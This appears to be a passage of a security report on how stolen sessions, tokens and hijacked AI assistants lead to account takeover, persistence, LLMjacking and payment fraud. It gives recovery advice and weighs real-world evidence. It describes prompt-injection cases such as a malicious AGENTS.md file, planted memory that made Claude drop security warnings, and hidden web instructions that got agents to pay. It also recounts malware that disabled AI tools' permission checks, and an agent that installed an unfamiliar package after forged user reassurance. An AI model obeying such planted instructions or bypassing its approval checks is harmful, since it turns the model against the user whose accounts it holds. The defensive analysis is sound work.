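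A thief who copies a user's mail token no longer needs the assistant. They can request any message within the token's scope until the token expires or the user revokes it. If the scope includes sending, they can also write to the user's customers in the user's name. Sending mail as the user is already a limited account takeover, because account takeover means gaining enough control of someone's account to act as that person.

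A thief with full control of an account can also change how the service recognises the owner. The thief can set a new password, replace the recovery address and approve new apps, and the developer may then have to convince the mail company that the account is hers. Most connector tokens don't allow these changes, because services usually keep those settings behind their own sign-in pages, so a thief with only a token has a reason to look for a stronger credential.

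### Why a copied session needs no password

A stolen session cookie or access token works without the password or second sign-in step because the real user has already completed both. Many services accept the credential from whoever presents it, so an attacker can use a copy on another machine. This is called token replay.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a real case in which a Russian-speaking criminal group ran imitation identity-check pages. The pages relayed the real check, which victims passed themselves. The group captured the resulting session and used it from its own machines.

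Some services tie a session to the device that opened it, which makes a stolen copy useless elsewhere but does not stop malware on that device. Shorter sessions also help, but users dislike signing in again. In June 2026 Anthropic fixed a fault that made its desktop app ask for a new sign-in every day once the user's claude.ai session was more than a day old. The fix implies that a session can last more than a day, and a stolen copy might too.

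Changing the password may not end the thief's access. The password and the token are separate records, and each service decides whether a password change also cancels the token. Many sites sign out other browsers after a password change but keep connected apps signed in, because cancelling their tokens would disconnect them all. An API key usually keeps working because it doesn't depend on the password.

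Revoking access may not stop a thief immediately, because some services check an access token's digital signature and expiry time without looking up whether the owner has revoked it. Suppose the mail service issues a one-hour access token at 10:00 and the developer revokes access at 10:05. The thief can no longer use the refresh token to get a new access token, but the existing one may work until 11:00.

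### How a mailbox opens other accounts

Mail matters more than most connections because other services use it to decide who owns an account. A thief with even a read-only token for the developer's mail can request a password reset from her payment service and open the link when it arrives. With permission to delete or move messages, the thief can also hide the evidence.

After the reset, the thief can get into her payment account if the service sends the code by email, but not if it requires a code from her phone.

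A token is also more useful to a thief than a single stolen message, because reset links often expire within an hour. A thief who must wait for the developer to start her assistant may get the link after it has expired, while a thief with a token can request the link and read it a minute later.

Many sites let people sign in with a Google or Microsoft account. An attacker who controls that account, rather than just a token that can read its mail, can also sign in to those sites as the victim without resetting any passwords.

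Assistants are gaining abilities that could help an intruder take over an account. In July 2026 Anthropic added tools to its Microsoft 365 connector that let Claude send and organise email and update mailbox settings, according to its *Release notes*. An organisation's administrators have to consent to the new permissions and switch the tools on. Once they do, an intruder who controls the assistant may be able to send messages as the victim and hide the replies.

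### The assistant's account as a master account

Anyone signed in to the developer's Claude account can now use many of her other accounts through it. A thief who has her Claude session never sees the credentials stored on Anthropic's servers, but can ask Claude to use her mail, shared drive, code host and payment service. Her approval settings still apply, but the thief now answers the approval prompts.

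The account also holds the victim's saved conversations and files. Since 5 November 2026, Anthropic has let subscribers to its individual paid plans in the United States link bank, card, loan and investment accounts too. Anthropic describes the feature as a way to see balances and ask questions about spending. A thief would therefore learn a lot about the victim's finances, though nothing in that description suggests they could move money.

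A browser extension may be able to use part of this access without stealing a session. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a demonstration in which the security firm Manifold Security made Claude's Chrome extension read Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar by having another extension forge the user's click. Claude's extension did not check whether the click was genuine. In the mode that lets Claude act without asking, the user would see no request for approval.

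An attacker with only a stolen web session should not be able to reach the developer's cloud console, because that connection runs through a local MCP server with a key on her laptop. Dispatch, a Claude feature for assigning work from a phone, removed this separation between the web session and the laptop for its users.

### Dispatch and the extension that approved its own requests

With Dispatch, a user messages Claude from her phone and Claude does the work on her desktop computer. Claude uses the files, connectors and apps she has set up there, as Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* explains.

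Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* (4 November 2026) describes how Forever Security reached Dispatch from a browser. Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, although the website showed no link to Dispatch. A browser extension with permission to control that site could therefore instruct Claude Desktop as if it were the user. In the demonstration, Claude did not install an unfamiliar package at first, but did so after receiving reassurance that seemed to come from the user. The package opened the Calculator app, which harmlessly showed that the researchers could run a program on the computer.

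Approval prompts did not help because they appeared in a web page that the extension controlled, and the extension approved them. Anthropic's Dispatch denies a request that nobody answers within ten minutes, which protects a user who is away or ignores the prompt, but not one whose prompt is answered by somebody else.

According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the attack required the user to have Dispatch turned on, be signed in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop, and have an extension that could run scripts on the site. The computer also had to be awake with the desktop app open. The extension did not have to be malicious from the start, because an attacker could use a compromised update or a flaw in a legitimate extension. Forever reported no real attacks.

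An extension with that much control of claude.ai can read the user's conversations even without Dispatch. Dispatch added the ability to run programs outside the browser, possibly on a different computer. Forever argues that an extension on an employee's home computer could reach a work laptop signed in to the same personal Claude account, an arrangement it has seen at its customers. The argument follows from how Dispatch connects devices, but Forever's published demonstration used only one machine.

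Anthropic accepted the report as valid in May 2026 and closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. In October it told Forever that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month. On its help page at the end of October, however, Anthropic described Dispatch as closed to new users and told existing users they could keep using it for now. It did not list the retirement in its release notes up to 12 November. Dispatch seems to have been in the process of being phased out but still available to some people, and Weizman described the flaw as exploitable until Anthropic removes it.

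Weizman also argues that removing Dispatch would not fix the underlying mistake, which is to treat a signed-in web session as proof that the user decided to run a command on her computer. The session shows only that somebody has access to it. He says Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions allow the same attack, but The Hacker News notes that he published no test of either.

Since June 2026, administrators on Team and Enterprise plans have been able to require members to verify a device before they use Remote Control to steer a local Claude Code session from it. This should stop a thief who replays a stolen session on an unverified computer, but it may do less against a malicious browser extension on a device the user has verified.

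### What a stolen API key permits

An Anthropic API key belongs to a developer's workspace and does not give access to the Claude account that holds her mail connector. An attacker can still use a stolen key for more than running up charges. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes a laboratory test with a stolen key, which the security firm Darktrace reported in November 2026.

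The test required the attacker to already have access to the developer's computer, which stored the key and was part of a simulated company network. From there, Darktrace used the key to open shared text storage in the victim's Anthropic workspace, through which it exchanged instructions and results with Claude Code. It also used Anthropic's file storage to extract a 1 GB file. All the traffic went to the address that Claude Code normally contacts.

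The key provided only storage and a channel that looked normal. Everything else, including the ability to start Claude Code with its approval prompts turned off, came from control of the computer. Darktrace tested only Anthropic's platform. It found no flaw there and had not seen criminals use the technique.

A standard API key could reach the shared text storage, while a token issued through Anthropic's sign-in process could not. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, recommends using such tokens where the platform allows them, and short-lived keys with a narrow scope where it does not. This advice costs nothing to follow, but for the second half of the attack Darktrace proposes detecting unusual behaviour, and it sells software that does this.

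### From one token to a cloud environment in three hours

Intruders can use a single stolen credential to take over a company's cloud environment before most companies would notice. In September 2026, Anthropic described break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. In one break-in, the intruders used a single stolen developer token to gain full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours.

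The group generally used one working credential to find others. For example, a token for a code host may lead to keys stored in a build system, and one of those keys may carry administrator rights. The group also copied databases of active sessions. After breaking into one software provider, it obtained more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft sign-in tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

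Those agents belonged to the intruders, who gave Claude a goal, such as finding what a credential could open, and let it examine the systems and write the necessary programs. Anthropic does not describe the hijacking of a victim's assistant in the three-hour takeover. The wider report does list victims' own AI agents among the places where the affiliates looked for tokens, and it mentions that opportunistic attackers use prompt injection against some AI deployments. The case is therefore good evidence of how quickly a stolen token can lead to a takeover, but it does not show that the attack began with a planted email.

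Anthropic had an unusually close view of the intruders' work because they were using its product. But it did not name the victim or measure how long the same takeover would have taken without AI. The three-hour figure comes from one serious case, and other victims may have more or less time.

In the earlier example, a thief stole a cloud key at 6 p.m. on Friday and had 63 hours before anyone noticed. At the speed of this break-in, the thief would have full control by 9 p.m. and keep it for another 60 hours.

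### What an intruder leaves behind

An intruder who expects the owner to cancel the stolen credential will prepare another way in, which security specialists call persistence. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates created new cloud keys in victims' accounts and forged sessions and sign-in codes so they could return after the victims replaced the original credentials.

An attacker with access to an assistant's account can also hide instructions in its memory. Cisco, which sells network and security products, planted an instruction in Claude Code's memory and found that Claude followed it on every later prompt. In a second test, the altered memory led Claude to omit the usual security warnings from its advice about storing an API key. A developer who trusted that advice might expose a new key soon after cancelling the old one. Radware's ZombieAgent demonstration misused ChatGPT's memory in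 a similar way.

A scheduled task can run without anyone starting the assistant, whereas planted memory has no effect until someone does. Claude can check a user's email every morning without a new request, and since July 2026 it has been able to run scheduled tasks in the cloud with none of the user's devices online. An intruder with a stolen session could set up such a task in a few minutes, and it could keep running after the intruder lost the session, even with the user's laptop turned off.

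A newly created agent, with its own instructions and connections, could last in the same way. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports researchers' warning that a single phishing link could have led to malicious agents in a company's ChatGPT workspace. Colleagues might mistake such an agent for one the company had approved.

| Left behind | Use to the intruder | How the owner removes it |
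|---|---|---|
| New cloud key or user account | Gets back in after the stolen key stops working | Delete it in the cloud console |
| Mail forwarding rule | Receives new messages, including reset links | Delete the rule in the mail settings |
| Planted memory | Influences later conversations | Delete the entry in the assistant's memory settings |
| Scheduled task | Repeats an action without a new request | Delete the task |
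| New agent | Keeps using its instructions and connections | Delete the agent and revoke its connections |

A new password for the assistant would not necessarily remove anything in this table.

### The order in which to revoke access

The order of recovery matters because a thief can use one stolen credential to regain another. If the developer resets her payment password while a thief can still read her email, the thief can reset it again. If she signs in from an infected computer, the thief may copy the new session. Anthropic found criminals doing this with fake AI applications, some of which imitated Claude Code. When a victim's stolen account was reset, the malware collected the next session and sent it to the criminals too.

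If she knows that the thief has an administrator key for the cloud, she should disable it at once from a trusted device, before she secures anything else. A colleague can do this while she starts on the rest:

1. **The computer.** Disconnect the suspect machine from the network and do everything below from a different, trusted one. If the machine might hold malware, rebuild it before signing in there again.
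2. **The mailbox.** Change the password, sign out every other session and remove access for all connected apps, including the assistant. Then check the recovery addresses, second sign-in methods and forwarding rules for changes. Removing the assistant's access here matters because a thief in the Claude account could otherwise keep reading reset links through the connector.
3. **The assistant's account.** Sign out all devices. Note any unfamiliar scheduled tasks and agents, since they may show what the thief wanted, then delete them. Turn off remote features such as Dispatch and cancel API keys in the developer workspace.
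4. **The connected services.** Start with those that can do the most damage, here the cloud console and the payment service, then the code host and the shared drive. Revoke tokens and keys in each service's own settings, because removing a connector from the assistant may leave a copied token valid. Look for users, keys and apps that appeared after the theft, and delete those as well.
5. **Memory and new connections.** Read through the assistant's memory and the instruction files in its projects before using it again. Reconnect services one at a time, with new credentials and only the scopes that the work needs.

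## Why would criminals want this access, and how would they profit?

A thief who takes over an assistant's account has to make money from it before the owner gets it back. Criminals had ways to profit from stolen accounts long before desktop assistants existed. Many get access with an infostealer, malware that collects saved passwords, session cookies, keys and cryptocurrency wallets from a computer. Others use phishing, which tricks people into giving up access through a fake message or web page. Both methods are cheap, so criminals have reason to target an assistant only if they can gain something more from it.

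### What an assistant adds to an ordinary theft

The most obvious attraction is that one program gives access to many accounts. A thief who phishes one Claude session can use all the developer's hosted connectors, whereas a phished password for an online shop usually gives access only to the account at that shop.

An infostealer already takes everything the browser holds, so the assistant's session adds less in this case. Okta, which sells sign-in security, examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and released free on the messaging app Telegram in August 2026. It found Google sign-in tokens on 4,144 computers and Anthropic tokens on 404. A criminal who wants mailboxes therefore has about ten times as many computers to try through Google directly as through Claude. The assistant's session helps the criminal most when the victim's own session with a service has expired, or when the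 victim never signed in to that service on the infected computer.

A thief can also use a hijacked assistant to search mail, files and code for valuable information before copying anything. A mailbox may hold 50,000 messages, of which the thief wants only the few about money. Criminals already sell help with similar sorting. Help Net Security's *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (2026) describes a shop found by Hudson Rock, a security firm that tracks infostealers. The shop's profiles describe who seems to own each infected computer, where that person works and which accounts are worth buying. But a thief who already has a copy of the mailbox can search it with any language model, without leaving strange questions in the victim's chat history.

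An assistant that can take actions saves the thief a step. After an ordinary phishing attack, the thief has to sign in and act in the account by hand. Instructions planted in an email can make the assistant share a folder while the user is waiting for a summary. The assistant can still do only what its access token permits, and a thief with a full session could share the same folder by hand.

A thief who signs in to a victim's account risks detection because many services look for sessions that suddenly move to another device or country. Okta describes special browsers and proxies that help criminals hide such a move. With a hosted connector, requests to the mail service come from the assistant provider's cloud whether the owner or a thief gave the instruction, so the mail service can learn little from their location. The assistant's provider may still notice a new device, and the owner may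 notice a message she did not send.

Criminals need the victim's assistant least for machine speed, because they can run their own AI agents, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did. A hijacked assistant saves them the cost of running those agents and can work while its owner sleeps. But faster attempts do not get them past a security check that works every time.

### Two weeks of attempts on Perplexity

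In October and November 2026, an attacker's AI agent spent two weeks trying to steal cloud credentials from Perplexity, which makes AI search and agent products. The attacker wanted to use two frontier models (among the most capable available) through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies. This was a real attack, but it targeted Perplexity's servers and did not involve a desktop assistant.

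The attacker created the first disposable accounts between 24 and 28 October, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). On 2 November the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It rotated through more than 40 accounts and about 290 proxy addresses, so no single account showed the full extent of the campaign. It also made 3,681 guesses at the names of stored files that might hold secrets. Perplexity says its checks on outgoing requests and permissions blocked every attempt.

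The attacker had left more than 10,000 files exposed on a server, and Perplexity used them to work out how the agent operated. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that the agent ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for testing a system's defences. The operator sets a goal, and Cairn records findings and assigns further tasks to agents. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 follow-up tasks over 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 at once. Perplexity counted 37 times when the agent marked a line of attack as a dead end. Later tasks returned to 19 of these and tried something new.

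The agent got further at two other companies, which Perplexity warned but did not name. At one, it found a customer's token in the deleted history of a code project. The token still worked and gave the agent administrator control of the customer's workspace, but the cloud credentials it obtained there had no permission to use Bedrock. At the other, it entered through an exposed demonstration system and collected passwords and cloud credentials over 15 hours, but its attempts to reach Bedrock from there also failed.

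NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026) reports that none of the campaigns achieved the goal and that Perplexity does not know why the attacker wanted the models. Perplexity has a commercial interest in its account because it credits its own agent platform with detecting the attack. Some of the evidence about the other companies comes from the attacking agent's notes, which Perplexity warns may overstate that agent's success. Still, the files show that somebody thought model access was worth a campaign against three companies.

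### Running AI at somebody else's expense

Security firms call the theft of access to a language model "LLMjacking". Anthropic says that thieves can resell a stolen AI credential or use it to run their own attacks at the owner's expense, and that the activity then appears to come from the owner.

Symantec, a security company, published evidence of such an operation on 21 October 2026, gathered with a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. An attacker's agent connected to the decoy and sent it a full set of instructions meant for a real model. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the instructions were to look for new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency-mining software on victims' computers. They allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval and came with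 about 74 tools.

The agent looked for model servers left open to the internet, company gateways to paid AI accounts, and exposed MCP servers. Symantec found no new techniques in the agent but argues that combining known ones this way lowers the skill an attacker needs.

The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests, most of them reconnaissance, attempts to use stolen keys, or searches for exposed settings. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) notes that the decoy did not run the attacker's tools. Symantec did not say how many attackers were involved or how many victims the agent had compromised, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. TechRadar nevertheless writes that the criminals stole login credentials, which a decoy cannot establish.

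Better evidence of profit comes from services that resell stolen access to AI models. In 2024 the security firm Permiso deliberately exposed one of its own cloud keys. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) reports that a sex-chat service began using the key within minutes and made more than 75,000 successful model calls in two days. Subscribers paid the service's operator, while the key's owner was billed for the model use. In May 2026, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests through a company's cloud account in two minutes. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* reports that the security firm CrowdStrike thought many of these requests came from the intruder's customers.

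Okta lists three recent losses from stolen AI access: nearly $1 million at one organisation, $600,000 in credits at an AI testing company, and a $25,000 bill for a software architect. The thieves probably earned much less. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found sellers offering discounts of 70% to 90%. At those prices, $25,000 of stolen usage would bring in $2,500 to $7,500 if the thief sold all of it.

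Access sold at a steep discount is not necessarily stolen. Kirk, who works for Okta, describes sellers who collect free trials and credits meant for new companies. One of them, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users. These sellers break the AI companies' terms of service, but no individual customer receives an unexpected bill.

Ordinary Claude users have lost paid usage too. In August 2026 Anthropic warned that infostealers were copying signed-in browser sessions and that thieves were using up victims' allowances, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning* (2026). OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026) reports that Anthropic revoked access, removed stored payment methods and refunded the affected users.

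### What thieves can sell or hold to ransom

| Stolen asset | Possible income | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records, contracts, research | Extortion or sale of the data | The victim refuses to pay |
| Passwords and sessions | Sale to another criminal | Expiry, revocation, low market prices |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Direct transfer of the funds | Signing keys kept on a separate device |
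| AI or cloud credential | Resold model use, cryptocurrency production | Spending caps, missing permissions |
| Mail and accounting access | Payment fraud | Checks by the payer or the bank |

Criminals ask for the most money when they extort victims. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from extortion or a sale. Anthropic does not report that anyone paid. SiliconANGLE reports that another group stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both.

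An extortionist needs to know which files would hurt the victim most. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a ransom negotiation in which the criminals presented a detailed analysis of the stolen files, including the personal data and legal risks in them. Sophos strongly suspects that AI wrote the analysis. A hijacked assistant could help with this kind of analysis, but so could any model the criminals run on the stolen files.

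Access to an ordinary infected computer is far cheaper. In the shop that Hudson Rock found, prices start at $0.25, and $10 would buy the data from a computer at a Canadian eye clinic, including 11 saved passwords and 574 cookies. The operator claims to have tens of millions of such data sets, but Hudson Rock has not verified that figure or confirmed any completed sale. However, the company matched several listings to real infections, some less than a day old.

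One seller claimed that an AI researcher's computer in New Delhi held working session tokens for Claude's API. Hudson Rock could not determine the type of token or whether the tokens worked. Its chief technology officer, Alon Gal, warns that a stolen browser session could expose company information through connected services. His warning is a reasonable inference from how connectors work, but neither Hudson Rock nor Okta reports a sale in which connectors raised the price.

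Infostealers have begun to target AI credentials. In February, Hurley (2026) reported in *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials* that IBM had found 300,000 stolen ChatGPT credentials in 2025, but that one of its specialists saw no sign that criminals were singling out desktop AI apps. By October, Check Point had identified Aokigahara, an infostealer that looks for Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot sessions, cloud access and developers' secrets (Boero, 2026, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude*).

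Another infostealer, WardenStealer, takes cryptocurrency wallets along with Claude Desktop settings and sign-in data for Claude Code and Codex. The security firm SpyCloud has counted more than 130,000 WardenStealer infections since August 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пароль больше не нужен* ("A password is no longer needed"). That figure does not show how many victims had a wallet or an AI account. A thief who steals a wallet's keys can empty it without using the assistant.

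### Invoices, payees, payroll and approvals

Payment fraud was already a large business before criminals could hijack AI assistants. In business email compromise, a criminal uses a real or imitated business mailbox to obtain a payment. Victims reported $3 billion in losses from this fraud to the FBI in 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FBI* (2026). Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts losses from AI-related cases at just over $30 million, or about 1% of that amount. The report's account of AI-related fraud covers deception, such as impersonation, but not hijacked assistants.

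If the developer's firm connected an assistant to its accounts, the danger would depend on which financial task the assistant could perform.

A false invoice moves no money until somebody pays it. The firm can cancel it before then, and a customer who compares it with an order may spot the problem.

Changing a supplier's bank details is more dangerous, because one edit can redirect every later payment. The firm can easily correct the entry, but that does not recover money it has already sent. The firm can catch the change by calling the supplier on a number it already had, and a bank can catch it by comparing the payee's name with the name on the account. Without such a check, the firm may not learn of the fraud until the supplier asks why it has not been paid.

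Payroll fraud tends to be discovered sooner, because employees usually notice a missing salary on payday. Before then, a payroll company can catch a fraudulent change by contacting the employee through another channel. Usually only one pay period's salary is at risk per employee, though the firm may have to pay it again.

Approving a payment is often the last step before money leaves the firm. Whether the firm can get it back depends on how it was sent. Customers can dispute a card charge. A bank can try to recall a transfer, but the recipient may already have emptied the account. Nobody can normally reverse a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team acted on 3,900 cases of attempted theft totalling more than $1.1 billion and had 58% of the money frozen. That percentage covers only the cases in which the team intervened, and victims may still have to wait to get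 frozen money back.

A hijacked assistant cannot complete a payment alone if the firm approves payments in its bank's app on a separate phone. That protection is lost if the assistant can both prepare and approve payments, although a payment limit or a second approver could still reduce the loss.

A fraudster can benefit even if the assistant has read-only access. The developer's mail shows which suppliers the firm pays, when bills fall due, what amounts look normal and who approves them. With those details, the fraudster can send a believable payment request from an outside account, so blocking the assistant from sending mail or editing payees would not stop the fraud. The only trace in the assistant's history might be an earlier search that looked like ordinary work.

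Attackers may not need to study a particular firm, since researchers have also found payment instructions for AI agents on live web pages.

### When does an attack pay?

An attacker's expected return is N × p × v − C, where N is the number of attempts, p is the share that succeed, v is the average value of a success to the attacker, and C is the total cost.

Suppose an attacker gets 100,000 planted emails to assistants, 1 in 10,000 succeeds, and each success is worth $500. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of a real campaign. The ten successes bring in $5,000 before costs, or five cents per email, so the campaign is profitable if each attempt costs less than that.

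Each defence changes a different part of the calculation:

| Defence | Illustrative change | Gross return | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $5,000 | $5,000 − C |
| Mail filter | N falls to 50,000 | $2,500 | Falls by $2,500 |
| Model that resists more attacks | p falls to 1 in 100,000 | $500 | Falls by $4,500 |
| Narrower scopes and spending caps | v falls to $50 | $500 | Falls by $4,500 |
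| Stricter checks on new accounts | C rises by $2,000 | $5,000 | Falls by $2,000 |

Approval prompts and sandboxes also lower the chance of success (p) when they stop an attack, and short-lived tokens lower the value of a successful attack (v). Stolen AI access lowers the attacker's costs (C), because someone else pays for the model used to plan the next attack.

The average value can hide large differences between victims. In the example, nine successful attacks might be worth nothing and one might be worth $5,000. In that case, spending caps for the nine victims would not change the attacker's return.

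An attacker can also choose a few valuable targets. Suppose they send 20 carefully written emails to people who can approve payments, each email has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding, and a success is worth $50,000. The expected gross return is $10,000, twice that of the mass mailing, although the attacker would get nothing about four times in five.

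## What has happened in real attacks?

Researchers carried out most of the attacks on connected assistants described so far, using accounts and computers they controlled. Criminals have attacked people who use AI assistants too, but news reports use similar headlines for three different things:

- **Misled assistants.** An outsider's content misleads an assistant into acting against its own user.
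- **Borrowed assistants.** An intruder who already controls a computer uses the assistant installed there.
- **Attackers' own agents.** An attacker runs AI agents against victims who may not use AI at all.

Attacks that mislead the assistant matter most to the developer, because she has to decide whether to keep her mail connected, but the evidence for them is the weakest.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

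Coding assistants look for a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they start. Programmers use it to explain how a project works, and the assistant treats its contents as instructions. In October 2026 Forever Security, the firm that reached Claude's Dispatch feature from a browser, said it had found a malicious AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file was in the Downloads folder and looked like ordinary engineering notes. It contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens.

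Forever says it stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage. It could not determine how the file got there. Its researchers assume a browser downloaded it from a compromised website, since sites can trigger downloads of some file types without asking the user. They reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. The malware was an npm package built for another campaign two years earlier, and it had gone unnoticed since.

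This is the closest publicly known case to a confirmed hijacking of a desktop assistant, but it rests on one security firm's account. TechRadar's report doesn't make clear whether the customer's own assistant had followed any of the instructions before Forever stepped in. The file worked on Codex and Claude Code only in tests, which show that it could work but not that it had worked in the real attack.

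Forever says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because their assistants are supposed to follow such files. The danger comes from starting an assistant in a folder where websites can leave files.

### Hidden instructions on live web pages

Several teams have searched the public web for text aimed at AI systems. Google published the results of one search in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Google first used software to find phrases typical of such text, then used its Gemini model to check whether each passage was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. Many of the early matches were articles about prompt injection.

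Most of the genuine instructions were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One page lured agents to another page that never finishes loading. A few pages contained requests for private data, but the example Google gave came from a website author running an experiment. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

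The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the number of pages, so the growth may involve very few. The archive also leaves out most social media and cannot contain the private emails and shared documents that researchers used in their demonstrations.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), an academic study, confirmed about 15,300 instances across 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly one for every 78,000. It treats them as part of a broader change in how websites respond to AI agents. The total is not a count of attempted thefts, because a hidden instruction can also be a website owner's attempt to keep agents out.

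Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, focused on harmful intent and described 12 cases in March 2026. In four of them, attackers tried to make an agent pay for something: a subscription, a donation, a pair of running shoes and a $5,000 PayPal transfer. Attempts to trigger payments made up 6.2% of the team's detections, while 28.6% were only attempts to make the AI produce irrelevant output.

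The most elaborate page in Unit 42's collection advertised military-style glasses with a fake discount and contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of this technique working against a real AI ad reviewer. The team rates severity by what the attacker intended, so a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if no AI has ever followed it.

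*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at the security firm Forcepoint, lists further examples, including a web page with a request for a secret API key. The same page includes an instruction to AI assistants not to reveal "the flag", which is what hacking contests call the hidden answer, so it may be part of a puzzle. Sewani documents text on web pages but no agent that obeyed it, although he writes that every case ends with an agent carrying out a real action.

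Adding these collections together would count some pages twice. The $5,000 request appears in both Unit 42's list and Sewani's, and the running-shoe page appears again in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

Zscaler, another security firm, describes the clearest attempt to make money from AI agents. Scammers filled a fake documentation page for a Python library with search terms so that agents looking for help would find it. Hidden text told the agents that fixing an error required a $3 licence key. Buyers could pay by card or cryptocurrency and received a fake key. Human visitors saw the same offer, so the scam could also deceive programmers. Zscaler traced it to a GitHub account with ten projects, each linked to a similar site.

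Zscaler has not shown that the scam took money from anyone through an agent. The scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, and Zscaler thinks the payments may have come from earlier attacks. Card payments would not appear in the wallet. Zscaler did show that the trap can work. It built a test agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and 4 of the 26 models it tried paid.

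### Intruders who use the victim's assistant

There is better evidence that intruders use assistants they find on a computer. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* describes two such intrusions, which the security firm Elastic reported in November 2026.

In one incident, an attacker connected remotely to a Windows computer and used Claude Code, through its VS Code extension, to prepare tools and reach an outside server over a concealed connection. In the other, commands that were run through the ChatGPT app on a Mac read an internal document about the company's infrastructure and then accessed the user's password store.

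In both cases, the attackers had access before they used the assistant. Neither case shows a flaw in the applications or a breach at Anthropic or OpenAI. Both come from investigated intrusions, so they are good evidence that attackers use assistants this way. They are weaker evidence that the assistant made the theft possible, because someone who can run commands on a computer can usually look for a password store without AI.

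The assistant may help attackers more by hiding their activity. Mike Nichols, a general manager at Elastic, says that when an attacker controls an agent, its activity "looks exactly like the employee who installed it". A company that has approved Claude Code expects it to run commands and contact outside servers.

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building JavaScript software. The malware collected developers' keys and tokens itself, but it also looked for AI coding tools on the computer, including Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. It tried to turn off these tools' permission checks, then prompted them to search for files that might contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. It published the stolen data in public projects under the victims' own GitHub accounts.

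The public copies of the stolen data leave little doubt that the Nx thefts happened, but they do not show how much the AI tools contributed. A malware author who asks an AI tool in plain language to find secrets does not have to list every place they might be. But the model may refuse or misunderstand the request, which is presumably why the malware also had ordinary code for collecting credentials. Removing the assistant would not have protected the tokens that this code found by itself.

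A criminal group called TeamPCP poisons the workspaces of AI assistants by planting files for them to find later. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), the group's credential-stealing malware DUSTMAKER, in use since April 2026, puts these files in the hidden project folders that Claude Code and Cursor use. TeamPCP sells what it steals or works with extortion groups.

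DUSTMAKER could mislead a developer's assistant as well as use it, because a file that malware leaves today may influence the assistant next week. But the malware has to reach the developer's files first, and by then it can steal many of her credentials directly.

### An infostealer that arrived through Cursor

On 23 April 2026, Field Effect, a security firm that monitors its customers' computers, detected the AMOS infostealer on a Mac. A Cursor agent session running Claude Code had downloaded and started it. Investigators had already linked the download site to fake Claude Code troubleshooting guides. Field Effect thinks somebody tricked the user into having the agent follow malicious instructions.

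Criminals had used such guides before to make people paste a harmful command into their own computers, a trick known as ClickFix. In this case the agent ran the commands:

1. The malware checked whether it was on a researcher's test machine, and would have stopped if so.
2. It displayed a false macOS message asking for the user's password.
3. It copied browser cookies, saved logins, SSH and cloud keys, and wallet data.
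4. It uploaded the collection to the attacker's server, less than two minutes after the first download.
5. It installed a second program, disguised as part of macOS, that would start again after a reboot.

This case falls between a misled assistant and a borrowed one. The attacker had no prior access to the computer, but apparently deceived the person rather than the model. If the agent had found the fake guide itself while looking for a fix, it would have been an indirect prompt injection, and the list of commands run on the computer could have looked almost the same.

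The agent also kept doing its normal work during the theft, so its harmless downloads and file reads were mixed in with the malware's, which made the attack harder to recognise. The evidence for the theft is strong because Field Effect recovered the scripts and saw the commands run, but it is less certain how the instructions reached the agent.

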